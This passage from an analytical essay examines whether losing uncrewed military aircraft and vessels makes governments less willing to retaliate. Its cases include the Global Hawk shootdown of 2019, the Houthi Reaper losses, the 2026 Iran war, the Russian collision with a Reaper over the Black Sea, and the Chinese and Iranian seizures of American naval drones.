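Trump still retaliated for the shootdown, approving cyberattacks the same day on the computers that the Revolutionary Guards used to control missile launches. Iran's communications minister said that the attacks had failed. On 24 June Trump imposed sanctions on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and on several Guards commanders, including Hajizadeh. The Algemeiner's *Trump Says He Aborted Retaliatory Strike to Spare Iranian Lives* (2019) reports that, according to Iranian officials who spoke to Reuters, Trump had also sent a message through Oman warning that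 an attack was imminent but saying that he was against a war and wanted to talk. American drones kept flying in the region.

### Why Trump called off the strikes

An analysis published by The World concluded that the loss of the Global Hawk did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. There is good evidence that this mattered. Trump mentioned at midday that no one had been aboard, before he received a final casualty estimate, so he did not invent the point afterwards to justify cancelling the strikes. When a reporter asked him on 22 June whether he would have gone ahead if the strikes had killed only 10 or 15 people, he answered that "anything is a lot" when the other side has shot down something unmanned. Bolton's memoir says Trump repeated "Not proportionate" on the night he cancelled the strikes. Bolton considered the cancellation the most irrational thing he had seen any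 president do, so he had no motive to make it sound principled.

Trump knew at midday that the drone was empty, but preparations for a strike continued until the evening. He said the forecast of deaths changed his mind. Many people doubted that story. Ron Elving of NPR thought it unlikely that a president would first consider casualties ten minutes before a strike, according to MPR News' *Bolton defends Trump's canceled Iran strike* (2019). Trump's fuller version, given on 22 June, is easier to believe. He said he had heard a rough figure earlier and had asked for an accurate one before he would decide, and was told 40 to 50 people at each site. For three sites, that would be 120 to 150 deaths.

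The source of the number is less clear. Trump said a general gave it to him, while Bolton wrote that it came from someone unnamed. One official told The Wall Street Journal that the estimate of 150 originated in the White House, and two others said the Pentagon's own guess was lower. Someone who opposed the strikes may have given Trump the worst figure available.

Trump judged whether a strike was proportionate by comparing the deaths on each side. Because the drone had no crew, no Americans had died, and he considered any number of expected Iranian deaths too high. This reasoning allowed for a response that killed nobody, and he approved a cyberattack on the same missile forces. American officers had been preparing the cyberattack for weeks or months, so it was not designed as a response to the shootdown.

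Advice against war also mattered, although most of the advice favoured strikes. Bolton, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and CIA director Gina Haspel all supported them, as Vice President Mike Pence did at first. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, urged caution, and the officials who spoke to The Wall Street Journal thought that he had strongly influenced Trump. Trump confirmed that the two had a long talk. Kim Darroch, the British ambassador in Washington, wrote in a cable that later leaked that the story about 150 deaths "doesn't stand up". He thought it more likely that Trump had never fully supported the strikes and was worried about how breaking his promise to stay out of wars would look in the 2020 election.

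Dunford would still have urged caution, and Trump would still have worried about the election, if Iran had shot down the P-8 instead of the drone. These concerns explain why Trump was reluctant to bomb Iran at all, as fear of a second Korean war explains Nixon's reluctance in 1969. The lack of a crew made it easier for Trump to act on that reluctance, because no Americans had died. It is impossible to know whether he would have bombed Iran if 38 Americans had been killed, and Nixon's example is a reason not to assume so.

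In December 2019 an Iranian-backed militia fired rockets at a base in Iraq and killed an American contractor. Militiamen then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and in January 2020 Trump had Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals, killed. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a legal defence written in the voice of the American government, presents the killing as a response to these attacks and to plans for more. Within seven months, Trump had cancelled strikes planned in response to the loss of a $130 million drone and ordered a far more dangerous strike after an American's death. This is what one would expect if there were a casualty threshold, although the embassy attack and the warnings of further plots also set the two cases apart.

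### Fifteen Reapers

The Houthis supplied something close to a test of whether repeated losses wear down a government's patience, which Lin-Greenberg's experiments left open.

The Houthis shot down the MQ-9 Reaper, a larger relative of the Predator that crews on the ground fly for surveillance and strikes. Reapers cost about $30 million each and generally fly above 40,000 feet, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Houthi missiles had brought down Reapers over Yemen in 2017 and 2019, and neither loss led to an American campaign against the group. Losses became much more frequent after October 2023, when the war in Gaza began and the Houthis started attacking ships in the Red Sea.

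The Houthis and the United States never agreed on how many Reapers had been shot down. In September 2024 the Houthis claimed to have shot down ten since the previous November. The Pentagon's press secretary, Major General Pat Ryder, called this "not accurate" but refused to give a number, citing operational security, according to ABC News' *US military acknowledges Yemen's Houthi rebels shot down 2 MQ-9 Reaper drones*. By late April 2025 the Houthis claimed at least 22 and American officials had confirmed 15, the military news site SOFX (2025) reported.

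On 15 March 2025 the United States began a large bombing campaign in Yemen, Operation Rough Rider. An official told ABC News that six of the 15 Reapers had been shot down since that date, according to Good Morning America. A different official gave the Associated Press seven dates, from 31 March to 22 April, so the two counts differ by one. The Houthis had shot down eight or nine Reapers in the 17 months before the campaign, about one every two months. Once it began, they shot down roughly one a week. A defence official acknowledged that more American strikes can mean more risk to American aircraft. The campaign therefore caused many of the losses, so the full total of 15, worth about $450 million, cannot help to explain why it started.

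The eight or nine earlier losses had together cost $240 million to $270 million, about twice the price of the Global Hawk whose downing nearly led Trump to bomb Iran. If small losses add up to a reason for force, one would expect some sign of it during those 17 months.

American forces did bomb Yemen in that period, but in response to attacks on ships. In January 2024 American and British warships and aircraft intercepted 21 drones and missiles in a single Houthi attack, and the two countries struck Houthi launch sites three days later, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Military Operations against the Houthis*. Ryder's refusal to publish a count also suggests that the Biden administration did not want to make an issue of its lost drones. A government that wanted to justify a war over them would have had good reason to publish a total, although militaries also have ordinary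 reasons to hide their losses.

Announcing the bombing campaign against the Houthis in March 2025, Trump accused them of violence against American and other "ships, aircraft, and drones". The next day his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the bombing would end when the Houthis said "We'll stop shooting at your ships, we'll stop shooting at your drones", as DW reported. Attacks on drones had thus become one of the declared grievances, and stopping them was one of the conditions for ending the bombing. Nothing similar had happened after the losses of 2017 and 2019.

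But in the same interview Hegseth said that the campaign was about freedom of navigation and restoring deterrence. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, gave the same two aims, and he said that the operation could end once the Houthis pledged to stop attacking American ships and endangering American lives. He left drones out of that condition, though he mentioned them elsewhere in the briefing. Lopez (2025), in *U.S. Punches Back at Iran-Backed Houthi Terrorists in Yemen*, a Pentagon news report, quotes his figures of more than 170 attacks on American warships and 145 on commercial vessels. (The report has him dating these from 2003, evidently a slip for 2023.)

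The attacks on shipping had far greater consequences than the loss of a few Reapers. Between November 2023 and January 2025 the Houthis sank two merchant ships and killed four sailors, according to WGCU (2025). Oil shipments through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea fell from 8.7 million barrels a day in 2023 to about 4 million in 2024. Shipping companies sent ships around Africa instead, which added at least ten days to voyages between Asia and Europe. Trump's national security adviser, Mike Waltz, complained that earlier strikes had been pinpricks and that one of the world's most important sea lanes had shut down as a result.

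The administration had ample reason to attack even without the drone losses, and their accumulation seems at most to have added one more. We can't tell what would have happened if the Houthis had shot down nine Reapers and left the ships alone. The case is also of limited use for understanding other encounters. The Houthis are not a recognised state, and the two sides were exchanging fire from January 2024, so most of these losses happened in something closer to a small war than to gray-zone harassment.

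The size of the owner's fleet also matters. The US Air Force was operating around 280 Reapers in April 2025, so 15 losses were about 5% of the fleet. The Houthi case therefore cannot show how a country with few drones would react. By August 2026 the United States had lost at least 45 Reapers in its war with Iran, roughly a quarter of the fleet, at $30 million to $50 million each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). Those losses happened in open war, so they are not direct evidence of how the United States would react to gray-zone losses. But if it took earlier losses calmly because it had plenty of spares, it may react differently to the next ones.

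### The Shahed near the Abraham Lincoln

The United States and Iran were already close to war when an American jet shot down an Iranian drone on 3 February 2026. American forces had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran. Trump considered attacking again in January 2026, after Iran's government violently suppressed mass protests, then decided to wait until more forces had arrived. The Pentagon sent the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* as part of that build-up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US F-35 Shoots Down Iranian Drone near Aircraft Carrier*.

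The USS Abraham Lincoln was crossing the Arabian Sea, about 500 miles from Iran's southern coast, when a Shahed-139 flew towards it. The Shahed-139 is an Iranian drone about the size of a Predator that can carry small weapons. Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, said that it had "aggressively approached" the ship "with unclear intent" and kept coming despite American measures to defuse the situation, which he did not describe. An F-35C from the carrier then shot it down in what Hawkins called self-defence (TWZ, *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone (Updated)*).

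Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, identified the drone as a Shahed-129, an older model. It said the drone had been on a routine, lawful reconnaissance flight over international waters and had sent back its pictures before losing contact for reasons Iran was still investigating. Tasnim did not accuse the United States of anything. As with Russia's denial in 2015, the vagueness spared Iran's government from having to respond.

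Neither side said how the drone was controlled. Tasnim said pictures from it reached a control centre, which suggests that a remote crew had a working data link until the transmission stopped. The simplest explanation is that the missile ended the transmission, but Tasnim's account doesn't establish whether the link failed before the American pilot fired. If it did, the drone might have been flying towards the carrier with nobody able to turn it.

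In both versions, the drone was over international waters, where it had a right to fly, but the two differ on how it behaved. American officials believed it was unarmed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine could not establish whether it had posed any threat to the ship. Hawkins cited uncertainty about its purpose and its failure to leave as reasons for destroying it. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's experiments were similarly quick to suspect a drone, but the Navy had recent grounds for suspicion because the Houthis had been firing Iranian-designed attack drones at American warships.

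On the same day, two Revolutionary Guards boats and an Iranian Mohajer drone approached the *Stena Imperative*, an American-flagged tanker in the Strait of Hormuz, and threatened to board it. An American destroyer and two F-16s went to its aid, and the tanker continued on its way. Hawkins said this happened hours after the shootdown, but Air & Space Forces Magazine put it hours before. If Hawkins was right, Iran could have been responding to the shootdown, but no one quoted in these reports suggested it, and Iran had harassed ships in the strait for years.

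The White House treated the shootdown as a minor matter. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that afternoon that Trump still preferred diplomacy and that his envoy, Steve Witkoff, would meet Iranian officials later that week as planned.

### The decision for war

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February. The most detailed account of the decision is a New York Times reconstruction, republished as The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). It begins on 11 February, when the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump in the White House Situation Room that a joint attack could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks and bring down its government. The next day, American intelligence officials reported that killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's military were achievable but a popular uprising was unrealistic. In the last week of February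 the two governments learned that Khamenei and other leaders would soon meet above ground, which gave them a brief opportunity to strike. On 26 February Trump told his advisers that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon or be free to fire missiles at Israel and across the region. He ordered the attack the following afternoon.

This account does not mention the shootdown. Advisers discussed interceptor stocks, the Strait of Hormuz, petrol prices and the midterm elections, and the only drones that came up were those Iran could mass-produce as weapons. The reconstruction relies on anonymous interviews and starts eight days after the shootdown, so it could have missed an effect on Trump's mood. Several advisers said he had effectively made up his mind weeks before the final meetings, and "weeks" could stretch back to early February. But the influences they described were much older or larger than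 the loss of one drone. They included Netanyahu's months of lobbying, Trump's long-standing hostility to the Iranian government, Iran's plots to kill him, and the confidence he had gained on 3 January, when American commandos captured the Venezuelan president without losing anyone.

The official justifications for the war support the same conclusion. In the report that the White House (2026) sent to Congress on 2 March, Trump cited Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons, its missiles and its support for terrorism. Waltz, by then ambassador to the United Nations, added Iran's attacks through allied militias and the failure of negotiations in his *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026). Neither man mentioned the Shahed. Both wrote of protecting American forces in the region, which could include protecting a carrier from a drone, but neither gave any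 sign of meaning that. According to the Miller Center's transcript of his televised address on the first day of the war, Trump cited events as old as the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983.

The legal defence of April 2026 is the most telling of these documents, because each incident it could list would strengthen its case. It argues that Iran had been attacking the United States for years, so the war continued an existing conflict. It lists embassy seizures, bombings, roadside explosives and more than 100 militia attacks in Iraq and Syria, and says that Iranian-sponsored attacks intensified in 2019. But it omits both the Global Hawk that Iran shot down that year and the Shahed that approached the *Lincoln*.

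No good source connects the shootdown to the decision for war. The shootdown was more a result of the move towards war than a cause of it. The carrier was in the Arabian Sea because Trump was already considering an attack, and the drone was probably there to watch the build-up. The day before the shootdown, Hegseth had told reporters that Iran could either negotiate over its nuclear programme or face "other options".

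### How much a lost drone mattered

The reasons given at the time show that drone losses mattered less and less to Trump's decisions to use force, even as the military action grew. In 2019 he planned strikes solely because of the Global Hawk shootdown, then cancelled them. In 2025 the loss of Reapers was one of several grievances behind his two-month bombing campaign in Yemen. In 2026 he started a larger war, and his officials did not mention a drone incident when they justified it.

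Trump's attitude to deaths on the other side also changed. In 2019 he would not kill 150 Iranians over a drone. In 2026 he approved a war that began with an attempt to kill Iran's supreme leader, after Vice President JD Vance had warned him that the casualties could be enormous. Bolton attributed the change to Trump becoming "more at ease" with such decisions in his second term, without thinking them through any better. That may be so, but the aims also differed. In 2026 Trump was weighing the deaths against Iran's nuclear and missile programmes rather than a lost drone.

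This supports Lin-Greenberg's thesis within the limits he set for it. Iran's reaction in February 2026 fits too, although Iran had strong reasons to stay quiet whatever it had lost, because an American fleet was gathering off its coast. Restraint over a drone does not prevent a war that leaders want for other reasons. It would be more worrying if such leaders used a drone incident as a pretext, but the evidence here is mildly reassuring. Trump's lawyers and diplomats could have cited two drone incidents, including the destruction of a $130 million American aircraft, but they based their case for war on American deaths instead.

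## The Russian collision with an American drone over the Black Sea, 2023

Iran and the Houthis shot down American drones with missiles, but on 14 March 2023 a Russian pilot brought one down over the Black Sea by flying into it, at some risk to himself. The collision raises the question of whether pilots take risks near uncrewed aircraft that they would avoid near crewed ones. But less than six months earlier, another Russian pilot had released a missile over the same sea near a British plane carrying up to 30 people.

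### The collision

The American aircraft was an MQ-9 Reaper flown by a crew on the ground. According to CNN (2023), it was 40 to 50 nautical miles southwest of Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014. That is far outside the 12-mile territorial limit.

Two Su-27 fighters flew around and in front of the drone for 30 to 40 minutes, American officials said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US drone-Russian jet collision swirls in debate*. Several times they dumped fuel on it, presumably to foul its cameras or engine. At 7:03 a.m. Central European Time, one of the fighters struck the drone's propeller, and the Americans had to bring the drone down in the sea, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023).

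Two days later U.S. European Command released 42 seconds of edited footage from the drone's camera, with a timed summary (*Camera footage release*, 2023). A Su-27 approaches from behind, starts releasing fuel at five seconds and passes over the drone at nine, which disrupts the picture. At 11 seconds the propeller is visible and undamaged. The next approach begins at 22 seconds. The jet releases fuel again, comes closer, and hits the drone at 29 seconds. The camera feed then cut out for about a minute, a gap the editors shortened. When the picture returns, the propeller is damaged.

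The camera cut out at the moment of impact, so the video does not show exactly how the aircraft touched. But the propeller was intact before the second pass and damaged after it, and it is hard to see what other than a collision could have caused the damage.

The day after the collision, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the interception and the aggressive flying were intentional but that he was not sure whether the contact was (transcript in Rev, *Defense Secretary Austin and Gen. Milley Hold News Briefing*, 2023). An American military official who had watched the video told the journalist Nick Schifrin that it was "not a controlled tap" and that the pilot had tried to pull away (quoted in Defense-Aerospace, *Russian Su-27 Collides Into US Air Force Predator Drone Over Black Sea*). The Pentagon thought the Su-27 was probably damaged too, although it landed.

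The collision was most likely an accident, since few pilots would deliberately ram a drone with their own aircraft. The drone's lack of a crew could still have been a cause, because pilots who feel free to fly closer to a drone will hit one by accident more often.

### Russia's version

The Russian defence ministry denied any contact. It said the drone had approached Russia's border with its transponder (the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity) switched off, entered a zone Russia had closed, and then lost control through its own "sharp maneuvering", according to China Daily (2023). The ministry put the crash at about 9:30 a.m. Moscow time, 27 minutes after the American time for the collision. Both times could be right if the damaged drone stayed in the air that long before its crew ditched it.

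The United States did not accept the closed zone, and American officials told CNN that Russia had never notified them of it. The State Department called the incident a "brazen violation of international law" and summoned the Russian ambassador, The Independent reported.

On 15 March the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, for the first time in five months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Shoigu told him that drone flights off Crimea were provocative and could lead to escalation, and that Russia would react to future provocations, according to his ministry's summary in Interfax's *Shoigu says drone flights over Crimea coast provocative*. Austin said the United States would keep flying wherever international law allowed. Asked whether the collision was an act of war, Milley said he was "not going to go there" and that the United States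 did not want an armed conflict with Russia.

### The wreck and the new routes

Washington saw little urgency in reaching the wreck before Russia did. Milley estimated that the drone sank in 4,000 to 5,000 feet of water. The United States had no warships in the Black Sea, and Milley thought there was probably little left to recover. He said the Americans had already taken steps to make anything sensitive worthless. John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, said that even if Russia found the drone first, its ability to extract useful intelligence would be "highly minimized", according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2023). The Air Force sent another Reaper to look at the crash site.

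If the American aircraft had carried a crew, commanders would have had to organise a rescue in a sea where the United States had no ships and Russia had a fleet. Rescues are dangerous, and a Russian marine died during the rescue effort after an Su-24 was shot down in 2015. Having no one to rescue probably did a good deal to keep the 2023 incident small.

The United States kept flying, as Austin had promised, but within a week it had moved the drones south, away from Crimea and the eastern Black Sea. One official said the change was meant "to avoid being too provocative", according to Liebermann and Sciutto (2023), in *US flying surveillance drones farther south over Black Sea after collision*. The drones also flew higher and stayed more than 40 nautical miles from the Ukrainian coast. A senior American military official said the new routes "definitely" limited the intelligence the drones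 could gather about the war, as Sciutto (2023) reported in *New US drone routes over Black Sea ‘definitely limit’ intelligence gathering*. Satellites could make up part of the loss, but they spend less time over each target. The same official worried that it would be hard to reclaim the old routes.

The Reaper that crashed was already about 40 miles from Crimea, so the 40-mile figure alone does not show how far the flights had moved. The officials' complaint about lost intelligence is better evidence that they had moved. Russia had therefore gained something by harassing a drone, and the consequences were a diplomatic protest and probably some damage to one jet. Lin-Greenberg concedes that a gain with such minor consequences invites repetition.

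American drones kept flying over the Black Sea after the collision. In August 2023 Russia said an MQ-9 had turned away from its border as a Su-30 fighter approached (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia’s Defence Ministry intercepts US drone over Black Sea waters*, 2023). In 2024 Russia was still threatening to respond to the flights (ABC News, *Russia warns it can respond to US drone flights over Black Sea*).

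### A missile near a British plane

On 29 September 2022 a British RC-135W Rivet Joint, an unarmed plane that intercepts radio and radar signals, was patrolling international airspace over the Black Sea. Two armed Russian Su-27s shadowed it for about 90 minutes, and one of them released a missile. Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, suspended the patrols and wrote to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. Russia replied on 10 October that the Su-27 had suffered a technical malfunction, and accepted that the incident took place in international airspace. Three weeks after the incident, Wallace told the House of Commons that British analysts agreed about the malfunction (*Ukraine Update*, 2022). He restarted the patrols with fighter escorts and informed the Russians in advance, so that the escorts would not surprise them.

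A BBC investigation a year later contradicted this account. According to RNZ's *Russian pilot fired at British spy plane, incident covered up as 'malfunction'* (2023), three senior Western defence sources told the BBC what the Rivet Joint's equipment had picked up from the Russians' radios. A ground controller had said something like "you have the target", and one pilot took this as permission to fire. His missile launched but failed to lock on. The second pilot swore at him, and the first pilot then released another missile, which fell from the wing.

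A leaked American document had already called the incident "a near shoot-down". American officials also told The New York Times that the pilot had misunderstood an order, although they said the missile had not launched properly. The British defence ministry said much of the leaked material was untrue or manipulated. It told the BBC that it had wanted to "avoid unnecessary escalation", which is not a denial. The misread order is the more convincing explanation, because the American officials and the BBC's sources agree on it and the malfunction story suited both governments.

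### How much the crew explains

After nearly killing up to 30 people aboard the British Rivet Joint, Russia investigated, offered an excuse and conceded where the plane had been. When it destroyed the American Reaper, it denied touching the drone, blamed the Americans and, according to the BBC, gave the pilot a medal. One would expect this difference if Russia feared the casualty threshold, but it may simply have thought it had a case against the drone and none against the British plane. The Rivet Joint had followed a flight path that Britain had announced beforehand, while Russia accused the Reaper of flying in a closed zone with its transponder off.

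The United States and Britain responded in the opposite way to what Lin-Greenberg's experiments would suggest. The United States protested loudly over an empty aircraft and published the video within two days. Britain, whose crew had nearly died, waited three weeks and then publicly accepted Russia's excuse. If the BBC is right, British officials had recordings that contradicted it. The presence of a crew may explain this difference too. A video of a broken propeller was unlikely to make Americans demand revenge, but a recording of a pilot firing at 30 British airmen could have put ministers under pressure to do something dangerous. Lin-Greenberg's respondents chose harsher responses when a crewed plane was lost, even if its pilot was rescued, but unlike the British public, they knew what had happened.

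The flights that followed don't fit the idea that governments take more risks when they have no crew to lose. Britain resumed its crewed flights, escorted by Typhoon fighters carrying air-to-air missiles, while the United States moved its drones away. The Biden administration was particularly anxious to avoid a direct clash with Russia, and fighter escorts would have endangered pilots to protect a machine. Even so, the crewed incident led to the riskier arrangement, with armed British and Russian aircraft flying near each other.

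Britain has continued the patrols despite further harassment. In April 2026, a Su-35 flew close enough to a Rivet Joint to trigger its emergency systems and disable the autopilot, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *RAF aircraft dangerously intercepted by Russian jets over Black Sea*. A Su-27 also made six passes in front of the aircraft, coming within six metres of its nose, according to the same release. The crew finished the flight, and Britain protested to the Russian embassy. Another Rivet Joint was over the Black Sea on 30 November, according to RIA Novosti's *Британский самолет-разведчик ведет патрулирование над Черным морем* (2026).

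### Flares over Syria

American and Russian aircraft also met over Syria, where the United States was fighting the Islamic State and Russia was supporting the government. On 5 July 2023 three Russian jets harassed three Reapers on a mission against the Islamic State. The jets dropped parachute flares in front of the drones, forcing their remote crews to take evasive action, and one pilot flew in front of a Reaper and lit his afterburner, according to Air Forces Central's *Russian unprofessional behavior over Syria* (2023). DW's *Russian jets harass US drones over Syria for second day* (2023) reports another encounter on 6 July, and Atlas News' *U.S. Air Force MQ-9s Harrassed by Russian Fighters for Third Consecutive Day* (2023) reports one on 7 July.

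On 16 July a Russian jet forced a crewed American reconnaissance plane to fly through its wake turbulence, which made the plane harder to control, according to Al-Monitor's *US says Russia damaged American drone over Syria* (2023). The plane was an MC-12, the type of crewed plane used in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. A week later a Russian fighter flew a few metres above a Reaper and dropped flares on it. One flare severely damaged the drone's propeller, but the remote crew flew it home.

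Russian aircraft also harassed people, however. They had been flying over American troops in Syria since 1 March, two weeks before the Black Sea collision, and had passed within 500 feet of crewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russian Fighter Damages Another US Drone, This Time Over Syria*. Task & Purpose reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had found Russian violations of the agreed safety arrangements already increasing in the last three months of 2022. The mild American response to the collision therefore cannot have started the harassment in Syria, though it may have encouraged it.

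### Testing whether pilots are bolder near drones

By this count, Russian jets harassed American drones over Syria on at least four days in July 2023 and a crewed plane on one. That ratio means little without the number of flights of each kind. If four out of five American aircraft that met Russian fighters were drones, the Russians were treating both kinds alike. The imbalance was greater over the Black Sea, where Britain was the only NATO country flying crewed missions, according to the BBC. Russian pilots may also have targeted Reapers over Syria because they were unprotected, since the Americans had fewer fighters available to escort them, according to *U.S. Drones, Russian Fighters Clash (Again) Over Syria* (Gordon, 2023).

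Distance is a better measure, and it does not clearly differ between crewed aircraft and drones. The fighter that damaged the Reaper in July 2023 was a few metres away. But Wallace told MPs that a Russian fighter had once come within 15 feet (less than five metres) of a NATO aircraft, and he described such flying as a danger to many lives. Counting the six-metre passes of 2026, Russian pilots have flown about as close to people as to drones in at least two cases.

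The tactics differ more. In these incidents the pilots dumped fuel and dropped flares on drones, but used close passes and wake turbulence against crewed planes. This supports the idea that pilots show less restraint toward drones, as does Shugart's (2024) point in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fuel dumping would have broken a US-Russian safety agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. But the most dangerous act, firing a missile, was against a crewed plane.

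Differences in speed complicate the comparison. A fighter cannot comfortably fly beside a Reaper, a slow propeller aircraft, so it has to keep overtaking, which raises the risk of collision. A pilot could be just as cautious as he would be near a Rivet Joint, a large jet, and still collide more often. The fair comparison is between Reapers and MC-12s, which are crewed propeller planes, over the same country in the same months. The incidents of 16 and 23 July are one such pair. They suggest that pilots are bolder near drones, but a proper test would need the closest distance in every interception, including the uneventful ones that governments do not announce.

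Orders or radio traffic that set different limits for drones and crewed planes would be even stronger evidence. The messages from September 2022 suggest how much individual pilots can differ. One pilot fired at the Rivet Joint, while his wingman, who had heard the same controller, was appalled.

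## Seizures of American uncrewed vessels by China and Iran

A ship's crew can carry off an uncrewed vessel, whereas a fighter pilot can only harass or destroy a drone. In December 2016 Chinese sailors lifted an American underwater glider out of the South China Sea, and their navy returned it four days later. In 2022 Iranian ships seized three American surface drones within a week and released each in less than a day. Nobody died in these incidents, and the United States recovered all four craft, although two of the surface drones came back without their cameras.

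### The glider off Subic Bay

On 15 December 2016 the *Bowditch*, an American naval survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and picked up one of the gliders, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, a Defense Department news story. The Pentagon said the glider was unclassified and recorded salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound (*Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident*, reprinted in Small Wars Journal, 2016). Such readings help a navy predict how far its sonar will reach. Nobody was steering the glider, which had just finished a preprogrammed survey route.

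China's defence ministry said its navy had acted to protect "the safety of navigation and personnel", as quoted in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. This is a poor justification, because the glider's owners were on the spot collecting it. An American official also said that it carried a marking in English against removing it, according to Reuters' *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016). Even if the Chinese sailors first mistook it for debris, they had no safety reason to keep it for four days.

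The United States protested and demanded the glider back. On 19 December a Chinese naval ship returned it to the destroyer *Mustin* near where China had seized it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). The Pentagon called the seizure unlawful and unprofessional and promised to raise any further findings in the two countries' regular maritime safety talks, but it announced no penalty. China learned little from the glider itself, since many navies use similar ones, but it showed that it could interrupt an American survey and face only a protest.

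### Three Saildrones in a week

The craft Iran seized in 2022 were Saildrone Explorers, unarmed sailing drones about seven metres long that carry cameras and other sensors. A Saildrone can operate by itself within an assigned patrol area, and its operators can also direct it remotely.

At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, the American Fifth Fleet saw a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards towing a Saildrone in the Persian Gulf. The fleet sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, according to the U.S. Navy (2022), which called the incident a foiled attempt to seize the drone. A timeline by the United States Institute of Peace counts it as a seizure that lasted four hours. The Navy said the drone had been in international waters. Iranian media, quoting government sources, said it had been in Iranian waters and spying on Iranian naval vessels, according to Defense Mirror's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian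 Attempt to Hijack Unmanned Vessel*.

On 1 September the *Jamaran*, a frigate of Iran's regular navy, lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea. The U.S. Navy (2022) said the drones had been at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane and that such craft had operated in the area for more than 200 days without incident. Two American destroyers went to the scene, and each launched a helicopter. The destroyers stayed near the frigate until it released the drones at 8 a.m. the next day, 18 hours after taking them.

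Iranian state television said the *Jamaran* had warned the American fleet, removed the drones to prevent an accident and released them in a safe area once the shipping lanes were secure, according to International Business Times' *US-Iran Showdown In Red Sea After Saildrone Explorer Seized And Released* (2022). According to The Times of Israel's *US naval drones briefly seized by Iran returned without cameras* (2022), an anonymous American official said the Iranian sailors first hid the drones under tarpaulins and denied having them. If the official was right, the safety explanation is not credible, because a crew removing a hazard has no reason to hide it. The four-mile distance also counts against the explanation, though less strongly, since a drone that has lost control can drift.

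Nobody outside Iran seems to know what happened to the cameras. According to Al-Monitor (2022), the Iranians may have taken them, or they may have come loose as the crew hauled the drones on deck. The Navy said the drones had been taking unclassified photographs, so the loss was probably more of an insult than a security breach.

The American response to the first seizure did not prevent the second one two days later. The ships that made the seizures belonged to different Iranian services, so it is hard to tell whether Iran planned the seizures together.

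### Between shadowing and shooting

Seizing an uncrewed craft is more escalatory than following it, because seizure ends the mission and lets the other navy examine and film the craft. It is less escalatory than destroying the craft, because the captor can give it back. Iran could not return the Global Hawk it shot down in 2019, and Trump came close to bombing Iran over it. The owner of a seized drone can demand its return instead of retaliating, and once the drone is back, both governments can treat the matter as closed.

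Clayton Robinson, a retired American naval officer, argues in AFCEA's *Robotic Pawns* (2023) that seizure suits the gray zone because the craft has no crew and the law is unclear enough to make an excuse plausible. Iran's behaviour in the summer of 2022 fits the point about the crew. In June, Iranian vessels approached the *Choctaw County*, a crewed American ship, at high speed and came within 50 yards of it. The Americans fired a warning flare, and the incident ended after about an hour, according to USIP. Ten weeks later the Guards towed away a Saildrone, an uncrewed craft. But the *Choctaw County* is far larger than a Saildrone, so the Iranians could hardly have towed it away even if it had been empty.

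Boarding a crewed warship means overpowering or intimidating armed sailors who have a right to defend themselves. They may resist, which could kill people on both ships, or surrender and become captives. North Korea's seizure of the *Pueblo* in 1968 killed one American, and the other 82 aboard were held for eleven months.

Not every capture of a crew turns into a crisis of that size. In January 2016 the Revolutionary Guards captured two small American patrol boats that had strayed into Iranian waters near Farsi Island, with ten sailors aboard. They released everyone after about 15 hours, less time than Iran held the two Saildrones, but the two governments were days away from putting a nuclear agreement into effect and both badly wanted the matter to end. Iran also broadcast pictures of the sailors on their knees with their hands on their heads, and freeing them took several telephone calls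 between the American secretary of state and the Iranian foreign minister. In the Red Sea in 2022, the ships on the scene settled the Saildrone seizure by talking to each other.

People were still in danger even though the seized craft carried no crew. To get two sailing drones back, the United States kept two destroyers and two helicopters close to an Iranian frigate overnight. A misunderstanding could have killed sailors on either side.

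### Seizures during the war with Iran

Iran has kept trying to capture American sea drones since the two countries went to war in February 2026. On 8 September the Revolutionary Guards announced that they had "trapped" a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre autonomous underwater vehicle that costs about $2.5 million, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon replied that the vehicle had malfunctioned more than a day earlier and carried no sensitive data or classified sonar, according to AsiaOne's *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Anduril, which makes the vehicle, said it had designed it for places where losses were likely.

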